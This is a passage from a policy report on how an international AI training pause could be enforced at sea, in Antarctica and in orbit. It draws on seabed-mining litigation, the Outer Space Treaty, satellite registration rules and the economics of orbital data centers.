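The lawsuit was the first contentious case to come before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. NORI asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry. According to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), the judges unanimously told the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions, but let the inquiry continue. The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) called this a victory for the rule of law.

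It is harder to say whether the contractors have done anything wrong, since a separate company filed the American application. Antsygina explains in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that the law treats subsidiaries of the same parent as distinct, which makes it difficult to blame NORI for what its American sister company does. Judge Kittichaisaree wrote that the Chamber could later decide whether this separation was being misused to evade treaty obligations. The clause proposed earlier would avoid much of the difficulty by making the parent company responsible for every entity it controls.

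The Authority's strongest penalty is to end the contracts. That might not matter much to a company with an American permit, although The Metals Company evidently still values its contracts, since it went to court to protect them. Its sponsors, Nauru and Tonga, have not restrained it either. Both signed updated sponsorship agreements with the company in 2025, after it had announced its American plans. They stand to earn income from mining, and if they withdrew sponsorship they would lose that income without stopping the American application.

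Other governments have some influence over the company's suppliers. Allseas, the offshore contractor that would collect the nodules, is based in Switzerland, and its ship, the *Hidden Gem*, flies the Maltese flag. Both countries are parties to UNCLOS and could forbid the work under their own laws. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) warns that companies mining under American authority face legal risks in other countries for this reason.

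In early December 2026 nobody was mining the Area commercially. NOAA had received more than 1,600 public comments on the mining application and expected to decide by the middle of the month whether to certify it, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026). Certification would mean that the company has the money and technical ability to mine and that its plan meets the statute's requirements. The permit would come later, and the company expects to have it before commissioning its collection system at sea, which is planned for the last quarter of 2027. Conservation groups are suing NOAA for certifying an exploration application, the Center for Biological Diversity announced on 30 September in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). TOML's contract with the Authority runs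 out on 11 January 2027 unless the Council extends it.

### What an AI pause could borrow

The Antarctic permit is the easiest of these tools to copy. A party could require its nationals to have a permit to take part in large-scale computing outside any state's territory. It could require the same of anyone who organizes such a project in its own territory or ships the chips from there. The requirement would not depend on who owns the site, so claimant and non-claimant states could both accept it. The pause treaty should state, as the Antarctic Treaty does, that nothing done under it affects territorial claims.

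Open inspection would also transfer. If inspectors could visit Antarctic stations, floating platforms and seabed capsules without a vote or a day's notice, the inspection regime would be stronger than anything in the MIRI draft. States might accept that where they have no sovereignty to protect, even though they would refuse it at home. Inspectors would have to visit far more often than they do in Antarctica, or leave monitoring equipment behind, because 1,000 H100s can cross the training limit in 12 days.

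Sponsorship could cover Panthalassa's floating nodes, which may not count as ships. A computing project above the chip limit could operate beyond national jurisdiction only if a party had agreed to supervise it, and parties would refuse chips, satellite links and insurance to any project without a sponsor. The pause should require sponsorship from both the state where the operator is incorporated and the state where its real owners and managers are. Parties should also check that a sponsor has inspectors before accepting its word, because a state with no AI expertise cannot supervise a frontier laboratory, even with a good statute.

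The conditions that made these arrangements work are harder to reproduce. Hardly anyone had money at stake when governments banned mining in Antarctica, and toothfish, the one Antarctic product valuable enough to poach, attracted an illegal fleet within a few years. The Metals Company had about $123 million in available funds in September 2026 and was losing money, yet with American backing it has seriously strained a treaty with more than 170 parties. A leading AI company would have far more money to resist a pause.

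Supervisors in both places also have few operators to watch, and those operators are easy to spot. The Authority has about 30 exploration contracts, and a mining ship has to stay above its site for months. An Antarctic expedition needs a ship or plane from one of a handful of ports. By contrast, the chips for a training run can stay in an ordinary building on land. Rules borrowed from Antarctica and the seabed would therefore be most useful for keeping AI projects out of remote places, where few companies have a reason to go except to escape the law on land.

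## Which state answers for a private satellite

No state owns outer space, but governments are more fully responsible for private companies there than at sea or in Antarctica. A satellite company's home state is responsible for what the company does in space even if that state never approved the mission, whereas a seabed mining company has to find a state willing to sponsor it.

### The Outer Space Treaty

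The main rules are in the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, known as the Outer Space Treaty. It took effect in 1967, and more than 110 states have joined it, including the United States, China and Russia.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming any part of outer space, whether by use, occupation or other means. No country therefore has territorial jurisdiction over an orbiting data center. Brazil, for example, gains no authority over a satellite that passes above it.

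Article VI makes up for much of this. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space, while the United States had just created a private satellite company, Comsat. The compromise allowed companies to operate there but made states answer for them. A state bears "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities also need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

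On land, a state is normally responsible only for how well it supervised a company, not for what the company did. Many lawyers think Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for the company's conduct in space as well. A pause treaty would forbid both its member states and private persons from carrying out large training runs, so on that view a run on a company's satellite could put the state itself in breach, however carefully it had inspected the company. A narrower reading treats Article VI as a strict duty to supervise. Neither reading helps against a state outside the pause, because nothing in the Outer Space Treaty forbids AI training. Article IV bans nuclear arms and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but few governments would agree that an AI model is such a weapon when nobody designed it as one.

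Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that has a space object on its register (the state of registry) has jurisdiction and control over the object and anyone aboard. That state can make laws for what happens on the satellite, much as a flag state can for a ship. The company still owns the satellite and its chips while they are in space.

Under Article IX, states must have "due regard" for one another's interests in space. A state that has reason to think its planned activity could interfere harmfully with other countries' peaceful use of space must consult them first. A state with the same concern about another country's plans may request consultations. Radio jamming or a risk of collision could count as harmful interference, but a training run doesn't disturb other satellites, so a government that feared the finished model would need some other basis for demanding talks.

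Article XII opens stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other parties, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice. Inspectors could therefore ask to visit a data center on the Moon, but they have no such right for satellites in Earth orbit, where companies plan to put data centers.

### Why liability does not cover a training run

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state liable for damage by a space object if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Each such state is a launching state, and a single satellite can have several. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if nobody was at fault. For damage in space, it pays only if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault. If there are several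 launching states, the victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them.

In January 1978, Kosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the cleanup, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

A forbidden training run would cause no damage as the convention defines it. Article I, reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, limits damage to loss of life, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. *In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026) notes that the liability rules don't suit even the ordinary losses of a data center, such as a data breach or an interruption of service.

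If a model trained in orbit later killed people, the victims' government would have to show that the satellite had caused the deaths to win compensation. By then the model might be running on computers all over the world. Compensation would also come too late for governments that had wanted to stop the model from being created.

### What a register records

The 1975 Registration Convention requires launching states to keep a register of their space objects and to tell the United Nations Secretary-General that they have set one up. Only a launching state can be the state of registry. If an object has several launching states, they choose one among themselves, but they may also make separate agreements on jurisdiction. Under such an agreement, each partner in the International Space Station registers the modules it supplies but may prosecute its own astronauts anywhere on the station.

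The state of registry must give the UN basic facts about each space object, including its launch date, orbit and "general function". It doesn't have to report how many chips are aboard, and it need only send the information "as soon as practicable". A satellite with 1,000 H100s could finish a banned training run in 12 days, quite possibly before the state had told the UN about the satellite.

### Orbit is not a legal vacuum

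A court can subpoena the company that runs a satellite, because its offices and staff are on the ground. The court cannot seize the satellite, but it can order the people who control it to hand over data or switch off the chips. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that computers in orbit would be beyond the reach of any audit or subpoena. Commentators often describe orbit as lawless because no country owns it, but Lupi and de Sá e Frade, two lawyers in Lisbon, write that orbital data centers are "not in a regulatory vacuum", since treaties, national licenses and the law of the state of registry all apply.

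Article VI puts the "appropriate" state in charge of supervision, and the treaty never defines that word. The JURIST commentary also claims that the article gives the job to the launching state, although the text does not name that state. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Space-based Data Centers*, from a technology industry group, reports that people usually take "appropriate" to mean the state where the operator is registered as a company. But the state of registry, a launching state and the state that hosts the control room could also qualify, and each may leave supervision to the others.

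Responsibility is harder to assign when a satellite is sold in orbit. The buyer's home state usually cannot register it, because it took no part in the launch. The launching states remain liable for as long as the object exists, even if they have no power over the new owner. In 1998 the international organization Intelsat transferred several satellites to New Skies, a new Dutch company. The Netherlands later told the UN that it was not a launching state but accepted responsibility for the satellites under Article VI. This was sensible, but another government might not have done the same. In 2007 the UN General Assembly encouraged states to report such transfers, but its resolution isn't binding.

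UN figures from recent years suggest that states have registered a little under nine in ten space objects. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives no state jurisdiction over an unregistered satellite, though its owner's home state is still responsible for it and its launching states are still liable for damage it causes. Space law has no equivalent of the rule that lets a warship board a stateless ship.

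Companies can also look for a lenient register, although they have less choice than shipowners because only a launching state can register a satellite. A company could launch from a country with weak supervision, or set up a subsidiary in such a country to buy the launch and argue that the purchase made that country a launching state. The Liability Convention discourages governments from allowing this because it sets no cap on what they might owe. That risk may seem small for satellites designed to burn up when they re-enter the atmosphere.

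### One satellite and four states

Suppose a Canadian company owns a satellite with 1,000 H100s and controls it from Montreal. It is launched from India. Luxembourg's government pays for the launch, which makes Luxembourg a launching state along with India, and the two agree that Luxembourg will register the satellite. A Brazilian laboratory then rents the chips and uploads a training job that exceeds the pause's limit.

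| State | Connection | Position under space law | What it can do about the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Owner and control room | Responsible under Article VI, and probably the "appropriate" state | Order the staff to stop it, and punish the company |
| India | Launch site | Liable for physical damage | Refuse the launch beforehand, but little afterwards |
| Luxembourg | Register, and payment for the launch | Jurisdiction and control under Article VIII, and liable for physical damage | Forbid it by law, but not send police to Montreal |
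| Brazil | Customer | No duty for the satellite | Punish the laboratory and cut its connection |

Canada matters most in practice because the people who can switch off the chips are in Montreal. If all four states had joined a pause with the treaty clause proposed earlier, Canada would have to forbid the company from doing the run, Luxembourg would have to forbid the run aboard the satellite, and Brazil would have to punish the customer. India would have to punish a launch provider that knew what the chips were for. If Canada had stayed out, Luxembourg would have undisputed jurisdiction over the satellite but no one within reach to arrest.

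The company might also sell the satellite to a firm in a fifth country, outside the pause, and hand over the command codes. Luxembourg would still be the state of registry and owe the other parties its best efforts to prevent the run. But everyone able to stop the run would now work under a government that never promised to stop it. A pause should therefore require the state of registry's approval before the buyer receives the codes. Once the buyer has them, Luxembourg could fine the Canadian seller only if Canada agreed to help or the seller had assets in Luxembourg.

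### Swarm launches without permission

Swarm Technologies, a Silicon Valley startup, is the clearest case of a company evading its regulator in space. It wanted to connect sensors cheaply by satellite. It applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio, to test four satellites called SpaceBEEs, each a quarter the size of a standard small satellite. The FCC rejected the application because American trackers could not routinely detect objects that small.

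Swarm launched the satellites anyway. IEEE Spectrum reported that the company delivered them to a launch broker in Seattle in November 2017 and that they went up on an Indian government rocket in January 2018. Fortune (2018) called Swarm the first company to launch satellites without permission from any government regulator.

The FCC learned of the launch only in March, according to In Compliance Magazine. In an FCC email of 7 March, *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside*, Serafini (2018) told Swarm that the agency had set aside a later permit while it considered whether the company was qualified to hold a license. Gizmodo reported that in December Swarm admitted the violations, agreed to pay $900,000 and accepted a five-year compliance plan. Swarm had launched three more satellites earlier that month, this time with the FCC's permission, according to Fortune.

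One commissioner doubted that the fine would deter anyone and wrote that bad publicity was more likely to work (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*). His colleagues, who wanted a higher penalty, had already rejected a settlement that agency staff had negotiated with Swarm. The episode did the company no lasting harm, and SpaceX bought it in 2021.

The United States could punish Swarm because the company was American and needed American radio licenses to do business. A firm with its staff, ground stations and customers abroad would have had much less to lose. Even in Swarm's case, about seven weeks passed between the launch and the discovery, long enough for 1,000 H100s to cross the pause's limit four times.

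Under the Outer Space Treaty, the United States was responsible for satellites it had refused to approve, while India, which launched them, was liable for any damage they did. A pause could prevent a repeat by forbidding parties to launch a computing satellite until the owner's home state had confirmed that the owner held a license.

### When a national statute applies in orbit

Article VIII allows the United States to make laws for the satellites on its register, but American courts will still ask whether Congress has done so. The presumption against extraterritoriality, which the Supreme Court applied to Antarctica in *Smith*, probably covers orbit too.

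Congress has expressly extended a few laws to space. Section 105 of the Patent Act, added in 1990, treats an invention made, used or sold on a space object under American jurisdiction or control as if this had happened in the United States. It does not cover objects on a foreign register unless the United States and the other country agree otherwise, so a company's choice of register can decide whether an American patent applies.

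Criminal law is less suited to satellites. Section 7 of the federal criminal code extends some offenses, such as murder and theft, to spacecraft on the American register while they are "in flight". Flight begins when the outer doors close after people have boarded and ends when a door opens on Earth to let them out. This definition fits a crewed vehicle such as the space shuttle, and a prosecutor would struggle to apply it to an uncrewed satellite carrying chips. The same section also covers crimes by or against Americans in places outside any nation's jurisdiction, but it adds no new offenses.

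The Disruptive Competition Project says people in the United States generally assume that the rules for an activity on the ground also apply to it in space. A cautious company might follow that assumption, but a prosecutor could not safely rely on it. Whether it is correct won't matter for engineers who work in the United States, but it would matter if foreigners abroad were operating an American-registered satellite. A pause statute should therefore cover every satellite that is on the US register or that an American person or company owns or controls, wherever its operators are.

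### The gap in American licensing

No American agency licenses computing in orbit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries, the FCC licenses radio, and the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce licenses satellites that observe the Earth. The office's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) lists orbital computing among several activities outside these agencies' legal authority.

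The FAA can still stop some projects, because it reviews whether launching a payload would jeopardize national security or the country's international obligations. If the United States joined a pause, a satellite built for forbidden training would fail that review. But the review is part of licensing an American launch, so a company that launches its satellite on a foreign government's rocket, as Swarm did, generally avoids it.

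The proposal would offer companies a "Space Commerce Certification" for new kinds of mission. The department would have to decide within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagreed, and would presume approval. It could refuse on only four grounds:

- The company is unlikely or unable to keep its commitments.
- The mission could harm national security.
- It could put the United States in breach of its international obligations or damage its foreign relations.
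- It could endanger public safety or other operations in space.

To impose a condition, an agency would have to show that the risk was specific and compelling and that nothing less restrictive would work. After approval, supervision could consist of little more than the company periodically stating that it was complying. The company would also have to report any change of ownership or control, and the department could then require a new certificate.

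The international obligations ground would give officials a clear reason to reject a forbidden training mission, but the certificate is voluntary, so a company could decline to apply. Making it compulsory would probably take an act of Congress. The department relies on its statutory duty to promote the space industry, which may be enough for a voluntary scheme but is a weak basis for banning anything. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. According to *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026), several Congresses and administrations have tried and failed to agree on a fuller system.

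The certificate was still at the trial stage in late November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Space Commerce Office Picks 4 Firms for Certification Pilot* (2026) reported that the department chose four companies from nearly 40 applicants on 12 November. One is Starcloud, which is developing orbital data centers. The Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification* page invites comments on a first draft of the application form. Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026) explains that a certificate issued during the trial has no direct legal effect.

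A voluntary certificate probably does not meet the United States' duty under Article VI, because a company that never applies gets no authorization for its computing. British law avoids this gap because the Outer Space Act 1986 requires British nationals and companies within its scope to have a license for "any activity in outer space". The Act can therefore apply to a new kind of satellite without a new statute.

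### Who should hold the register

Muhammad Rabeet Ali, of the University of London, proposes that a state should need a genuine link with a satellite before it may register it. Otherwise, he argues, where a company registers its satellites could determine which law governs the world's data, a risk he calls "orbital regulatory arbitrage" (Legal Theory Blog, *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres*, 2026).

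A rule for satellites would have to define the link between a satellite and its state of registry and let other states act when that link is missing, neither of which the genuine-link rule for ships does. It could require the company's managers or control room to be in the state of registry, and parties could refuse launches, ground stations and radio frequencies to satellites that did not meet this requirement.

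The rule would also conflict with the Registration Convention when a satellite is sold. The buyer's home state may then have the only genuine link, but it cannot register the satellite unless it took part in the launch. Governments would have to permit transfers between registers, and the launching states would want the new state to cover their liability. Even then, the rule would not affect a company that is really based in a state outside the pause. It would mainly stop companies based in party states from registering satellites elsewhere.

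A separate question is whose law applies to the data and software aboard a satellite. In Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), Joseph Yaffe, an executive at the space company Aetherflux, proposes treating an American-licensed satellite as American soil for data privacy and export control. Other countries' data laws would apply only where data goes up to the satellite or comes back down, not in every country it passes over. To qualify, the operator would have to prove cryptographically that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

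Part of Yaffe's proposal would help a pause. It would remove any doubt that the state of registry may regulate the computing as well as the hardware, and inspectors could use the tamper checks. But it would also make data in orbit subject "only" to the law of the state of registry. In the four-state example, that would give Canada and Brazil, the two states best placed to stop the run, reason to doubt whether they could apply their own laws to it. It would also make a lax register far more valuable. Yaffe's company would benefit from having one set of rules to follow and can reasonably want that, but this is a poor reason to exclude the other states. A pause treaty should confirm the authority of the state of registry without displacing that of the owner's, operator's or customer's state.

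Some countries could influence registration sooner by restricting access to their markets. A draft EU Space Act would let certain companies supply space data in the EU only if it came from satellites on the EU's register, according to Lupi and de Sá e Frade, who warn that the text may still change. A similar rule for AI could keep a model trained on an unapproved satellite off the European market, though it would not prevent private use. The Disruptive Competition Project suggests that Congress ban flags of convenience in space and state that operators there must follow the same rules as on the ground, where practicable. Congress could do both for American companies without waiting for a treaty.

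## Data centers in orbit under a pause

None of the AI chips known to be in orbit today could break the pause's limits. Starcloud, a startup in Washington state, launched a single Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and says it was the first company to train an AI model in space. That chip would need 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had twelve working satellites by May 2026 and had run a language model from Alibaba, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study by the research group Forethought. Chinese reports put the satellites' combined capacity at about 5 quadrillion operations a second, roughly that of two or three H100s.

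Google's first prototype for Project Suncatcher, its research program on computing in space, carries four of the company's own AI chips and has about one kilowatt of solar power. It launched on a SpaceX rocket with 129 other payloads, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them. It has also booked a launch on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

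### What companies have asked to launch

The FCC has accepted four applications for orbital data centers, according to Mondaq. It approved the largest, SpaceX's plan for up to one million satellites, on 25 November 2026. It called this the first American authorization of its kind, so the other three were still waiting:

- Orbital, a Los Angeles startup, applied for 100,000 satellites in June (Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation* (2026)). TelecomTV's *Orbital unveils plan to trial space datacentres* gives April 2027 as the date of its first test launch.
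- Starcloud wants 88,000, and the FCC accepted its application in March (Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026)).
- Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, also applied in March, for 51,600 (Broadband Breakfast's *Blue Origin Submits Satellite Application for Space-Based Data Centers* (2026)).

SpaceX calls its system Starmind. To keep its FCC authorization, the company must have one satellite in service by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). SpaceX expects to start as early as 2028 (CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*). But it has warned investors that the technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report relayed by Via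 Satellite (2026).

Some of these satellites will probably never fly. RCR Wireless' *A face-off in space* (2026) describes a growing list of "paper satellites", which companies register mainly to reserve radio frequencies and orbits. National Law Review's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026) explains that in July the FCC dropped the bond that many operators had to post in case they failed to launch. Speculative applications therefore cost less now.

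### Cost, heat and repairs

Forethought concludes that orbital data centers could compete with those on land within three to five years if SpaceX's Starship rocket becomes fully reusable. It doubts they will supply a meaningful share of computing before 2030. Their main advantage is that a solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground.

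The main obstacle is the cost of launch, now about $1,500 a kilogram. Forethought estimates that a gigawatt of computing in orbit would cost $48.2 billion over five years if launches cost $250 a kilogram, and $35.0 billion if they cost $100. The same computing on land would cost $36.8 billion to $42.5 billion. The $100 price assumes that SpaceX can fly each Starship about ten times. In May SpaceX had not caught the rocket's upper stage on its return. By late November it had caught one, though the booster had exploded a day earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

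Others doubt that costs will fall far enough. Gartner analyst Bill Ray wrote that "the economics do not work", and the astrophysicist Adam Becker called the million-satellite plan "a fantasy" in WBJB's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). Google thinks orbital computing could become feasible around 2035 if launches cost about $200 a kilogram by then. Regulators also limit Starship to 145 launches a year, enough to launch about half a gigawatt. At that rate SpaceX would need 350 years to launch all of Starmind, which Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026) calculates at 175 gigawatts.

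Cooling is difficult because space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. Forethought estimates that modern radiators could shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with 13 on the International Space Station. It estimates that they would make up 2 to 5 percent of total cost. Nobody has flown such radiators at the necessary scale.

The published design for Starmind suggests heat could still be a problem. Each satellite would have a 110-square-meter radiator array, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, and an average computing load of 175 kilowatts (kW), according to Live Trading News. A radiator of that size would shed about 95 kW at 40°C, by Forethought's figures. SpaceX could run it hotter, but Forethought expects the chips to limit the coolant to about 60°C. Unless SpaceX has a better way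 to shed heat, the satellites will often have to run below their planned power.

Repairs and communications are also difficult. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of the chips fail each year and that nobody can replace them, which would leave 38 percent dead after five years. Today's laser links between satellites are far too slow for the largest training runs, so Forethought expects early orbital data centers mainly to run models that have already been trained.

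### One satellite with 77 chips

Whoever enforces a pause has to consider much smaller projects than these, because a single satellite could break the limits. The power in Orbital's application works out at 100 kW per satellite. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip, so 100 kW could run about 77 H100s. That is nearly five times the 16-chip limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

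The table applies the same ratio and the draft's assumptions about chip speed to other satellites. SpaceX's V3 Starlink is a communications satellite, included to show what its power supply could run.

| Satellite | Power | H100s it could run | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the 16-chip limit | 21 kW | 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| V3 Starlink, if it carried chips | 50 kW | 38 | 3 days | 308 days |
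| Orbital | 100 kW | 77 | 1.5 days | 152 days |
| Starmind, average load | 175 kW | 134 | 21 hours | 87 days |

Orbital's 100 kW satellite could power 67 chips at 1.5 kW per chip, the ratio Teague and colleagues use for underwater data centers, and would take 175 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Newer chips would be faster. Live Trading News allows 2.5 kW for each of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so the satellite could power 40 of them. If each did five times the work of an H100, which is probably a cautious guess, the satellite would reach the same total in 58 days.

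The technical problems that worry investors would barely slow this run. Chip failures at Forethought's rate would add about three days. Slow laser links would matter only if the operator split the run between satellites, because cables would connect the chips within a single satellite. Starcloud's planned links would carry up to 25 gigabits a second over long distances, so sending one full set of updates for a model with 90 billion parameters would take about a minute. An operator using several satellites would therefore need a training method that exchanges updates less often.

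High launch costs wouldn't stop a determined violator either. Under Forethought's more cautious radiator estimates, a 100 kW satellite would weigh about 4.4 tonnes. Launching it would cost about $6.6 million at today's price, and its 77 H100s would cost about $2.4 million at the 2025 price. But renting enough chips on land for the same run would cost only about $700,000, so a group would need a reason other than cost to choose orbit.

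### What inspectors could check

The draft depends on inspectors being able to reach the chips, but they cannot visit a satellite. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have ongoing physical access at first, because they think reliable checks on how a chip is used will probably require it. The draft's challenge inspections would also fail, because no country hosts a satellite as it hosts a building, and the state of registry would have no practical way to let anyone inside. Forethought notes that companies can build satellites with no docking ports or external data connections, which would keep out inspectors as well as thieves.

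The draft's register of chips would also become inaccurate, because nobody could certify that a broken chip in orbit had been destroyed. Broken chips would stay on the register until the satellite burned up.

Inspectors could still estimate the size of a satellite's solar panels from the ground. That size limits how much computing the satellite can do, because it can't draw extra power from a grid. With panels like those on the V3 Starlink, 100 kW would take about 510 square meters, the area of two tennis courts. But inspectors couldn't tell what the panels were powering. An operator could disguise 38 H100s as a communications satellite by leaving out most of the radio equipment. The satellite's heat would show how much power it was using, but not whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one.

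Laser links between satellites also make it unclear what counts as one cluster, because the draft's limit applies to linked chips. Google's long-term design for Suncatcher has 81 satellites flying within a radius of one kilometer. Even with four chips each, like the prototype, they would have 324 chips in total, but each satellite would be exempt if inspectors counted it separately. The treaty should count satellites together whenever their links are fast enough for them to share a training run. Regulators would have to lower that speed threshold as training methods improved.

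### From chip sale to shutdown

Governments have several chances to stop a forbidden satellite, most of them before or during launch. In the table, a state "refuses" if it will not help enforce the pause.

| Control point | State that holds it | If that state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | States that design, make or sell the chips | The operator can buy them openly |
| Payload review | State that licenses the launch | The satellite may fly without anyone counting its chips |
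| Launch license | State of the launch site or the launch company | Other states can only deny their own rockets and sites |
| Radio license | State that authorizes the operator's frequencies | Others can refuse radio access in their own territory |
| Ground stations | Each state that hosts one | The operator needs only one willing host |
| Operator's staff | State where they work | Nobody can compel them while they stay there |
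| Shutdown or deorbit | State of registry in law, but in practice the state where the people with the codes work | The satellite keeps running until it fails |

Controls on chip sales have to cover ordinary data center chips. Jewett (2026) reported in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* that on 1 December Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it redesigned with SpaceX for use in space. Restricting only that product would not be enough, because Starcloud has already flown an H100. Google's chips also survived about twenty times the radiation of five years in a low orbit.

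Launch is probably the best point to stop a violator. A group could not build an orbital rocket unnoticed, and only the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and Europe have rockets able to lift a 4.4-tonne satellite. Inspectors could count the satellite's chips and stay with it until the launch crew sealed it inside the rocket. In the United States, the FAA could use its payload review to make this inspection a condition of the launch license.

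The radio license is a weaker control because companies are turning to lasers, which it doesn't cover. The FCC's approval for Starmind covers backup radio links for tracking, commands and emergencies, according to TechRadar's *'This will be a great asset to America and the world'*. Most of Starmind's data would travel by laser through SpaceX's Starlink network. The FCC also set aside environmental objections because it had no authority over them. It would probably treat objections to AI training the same way unless Congress gave it that authority.

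Starcloud also plans to send data through Starlink, so the US government could isolate its satellites by ordering SpaceX to cut them off. A foreign operator with its own ground station would not depend on Starlink, and it would need very little contact time to download a model. The weights of a 90-billion-parameter model take up about 180 gigabytes, which would take 24 minutes to download at one gigabit a second, or about three passes over the station.

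The FCC has made it easier to connect a ground station to a new satellite, in order to help companies that rent out ground stations. Since August 2025, an operator has been able to license a station without naming any satellite and add one later by notifying the FCC, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Adopts New Satellite Licensing Reforms* (2025). A pause statute should require approval before a station connects to any satellite above the chip limit.

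Once the satellite is running, governments depend on the people who hold its command codes to shut it down. If those people are in a country that has joined the pause, a court can order them to switch off the chips. Investigators should copy the satellite's logs before anyone deorbits it, because re-entry would destroy them. If the codes are out of reach, other governments may have to wait a long time for the satellite to fall. A satellite at 500 kilometers will usually fall within several years. One at 1,000 kilometers, near the top of Starmind's authorized range, could stay up for centuries, though its chips would fail much sooner.

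### Disabling a satellite by force

Destroying another country's satellite would be hard to justify legally. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization, and a state would probably treat an attack on a satellite it had registered as a use of force against itself. The attacker could also owe compensation if the debris damaged other satellites. Jamming a satellite or damaging its electronics would leave little or no debris, but doing so without the responsible state's consent would still invite legal challenges.

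The debris would also endanger spacecraft from countries outside the dispute. When China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in 2007, it created more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris, many of which stayed in orbit for years. A Russian test in 2021 produced about 1,500 and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. Data centers would concentrate in sun-synchronous orbits, which get nearly constant sunlight and are already among the most littered. Forethought warns that collisions there could set off a chain reaction that makes some orbits unusable.

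### Hidden satellites and defecting governments

Nobody can launch a rocket in secret, because early-warning satellites detect the heat of its engines and several countries track what reaches orbit. A data center is therefore harder to hide in orbit than in a warehouse, and some advocates of a pause may conclude that they can ignore orbit.

But observers who see a launch can't tell from that what is on board, and American regulators missed Swarm's satellites at first. Such mistakes are easier to make when a rocket carries more than a hundred payloads for different customers. By Forethought's estimates, a satellite with 16 to 38 H100s would weigh about one to two tonnes, and a launch company might accept the owner's description of it. Inspecting payloads before launch would mostly solve this problem in countries that had joined the pause.

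The more serious risk is a government with its own rockets that breaks or leaves the pause. Such a government could train models more cheaply on land, but it might choose orbit if it feared sabotage or attack. Foreign agents couldn't get near the chips, and anyone who destroyed the satellites would risk damaging their own.

SpaceX could also convert satellites that it had launched legally to training. If the pause allowed Starmind to run existing models, SpaceX's 100,000 satellites in 2035 could have the computing power of about 13 million H100s. Slow links might prevent SpaceX from combining them for one large training run, but each satellite alone could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months. If the United States left the pause and expelled inspectors from its data centers on land, China would know at once, but satellites could switch from running models to training them without any visible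 change. If China expanded Three-Body, it would have similar satellites, and the United States would have the same reason to worry.

### Three possible rules

Governments could ban covered clusters in orbit altogether. Inspectors would then only need to count chips before launch, not monitor the satellite afterwards. The ban would also prevent either leading power from building a large reserve of computing capacity in space. It would disrupt little today, since no known satellite exceeds the limit, but resistance will grow as companies invest. Orbital data centers are already central to SpaceX's AI plans, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). The company would therefore fight a ban, and the US government might take its side.

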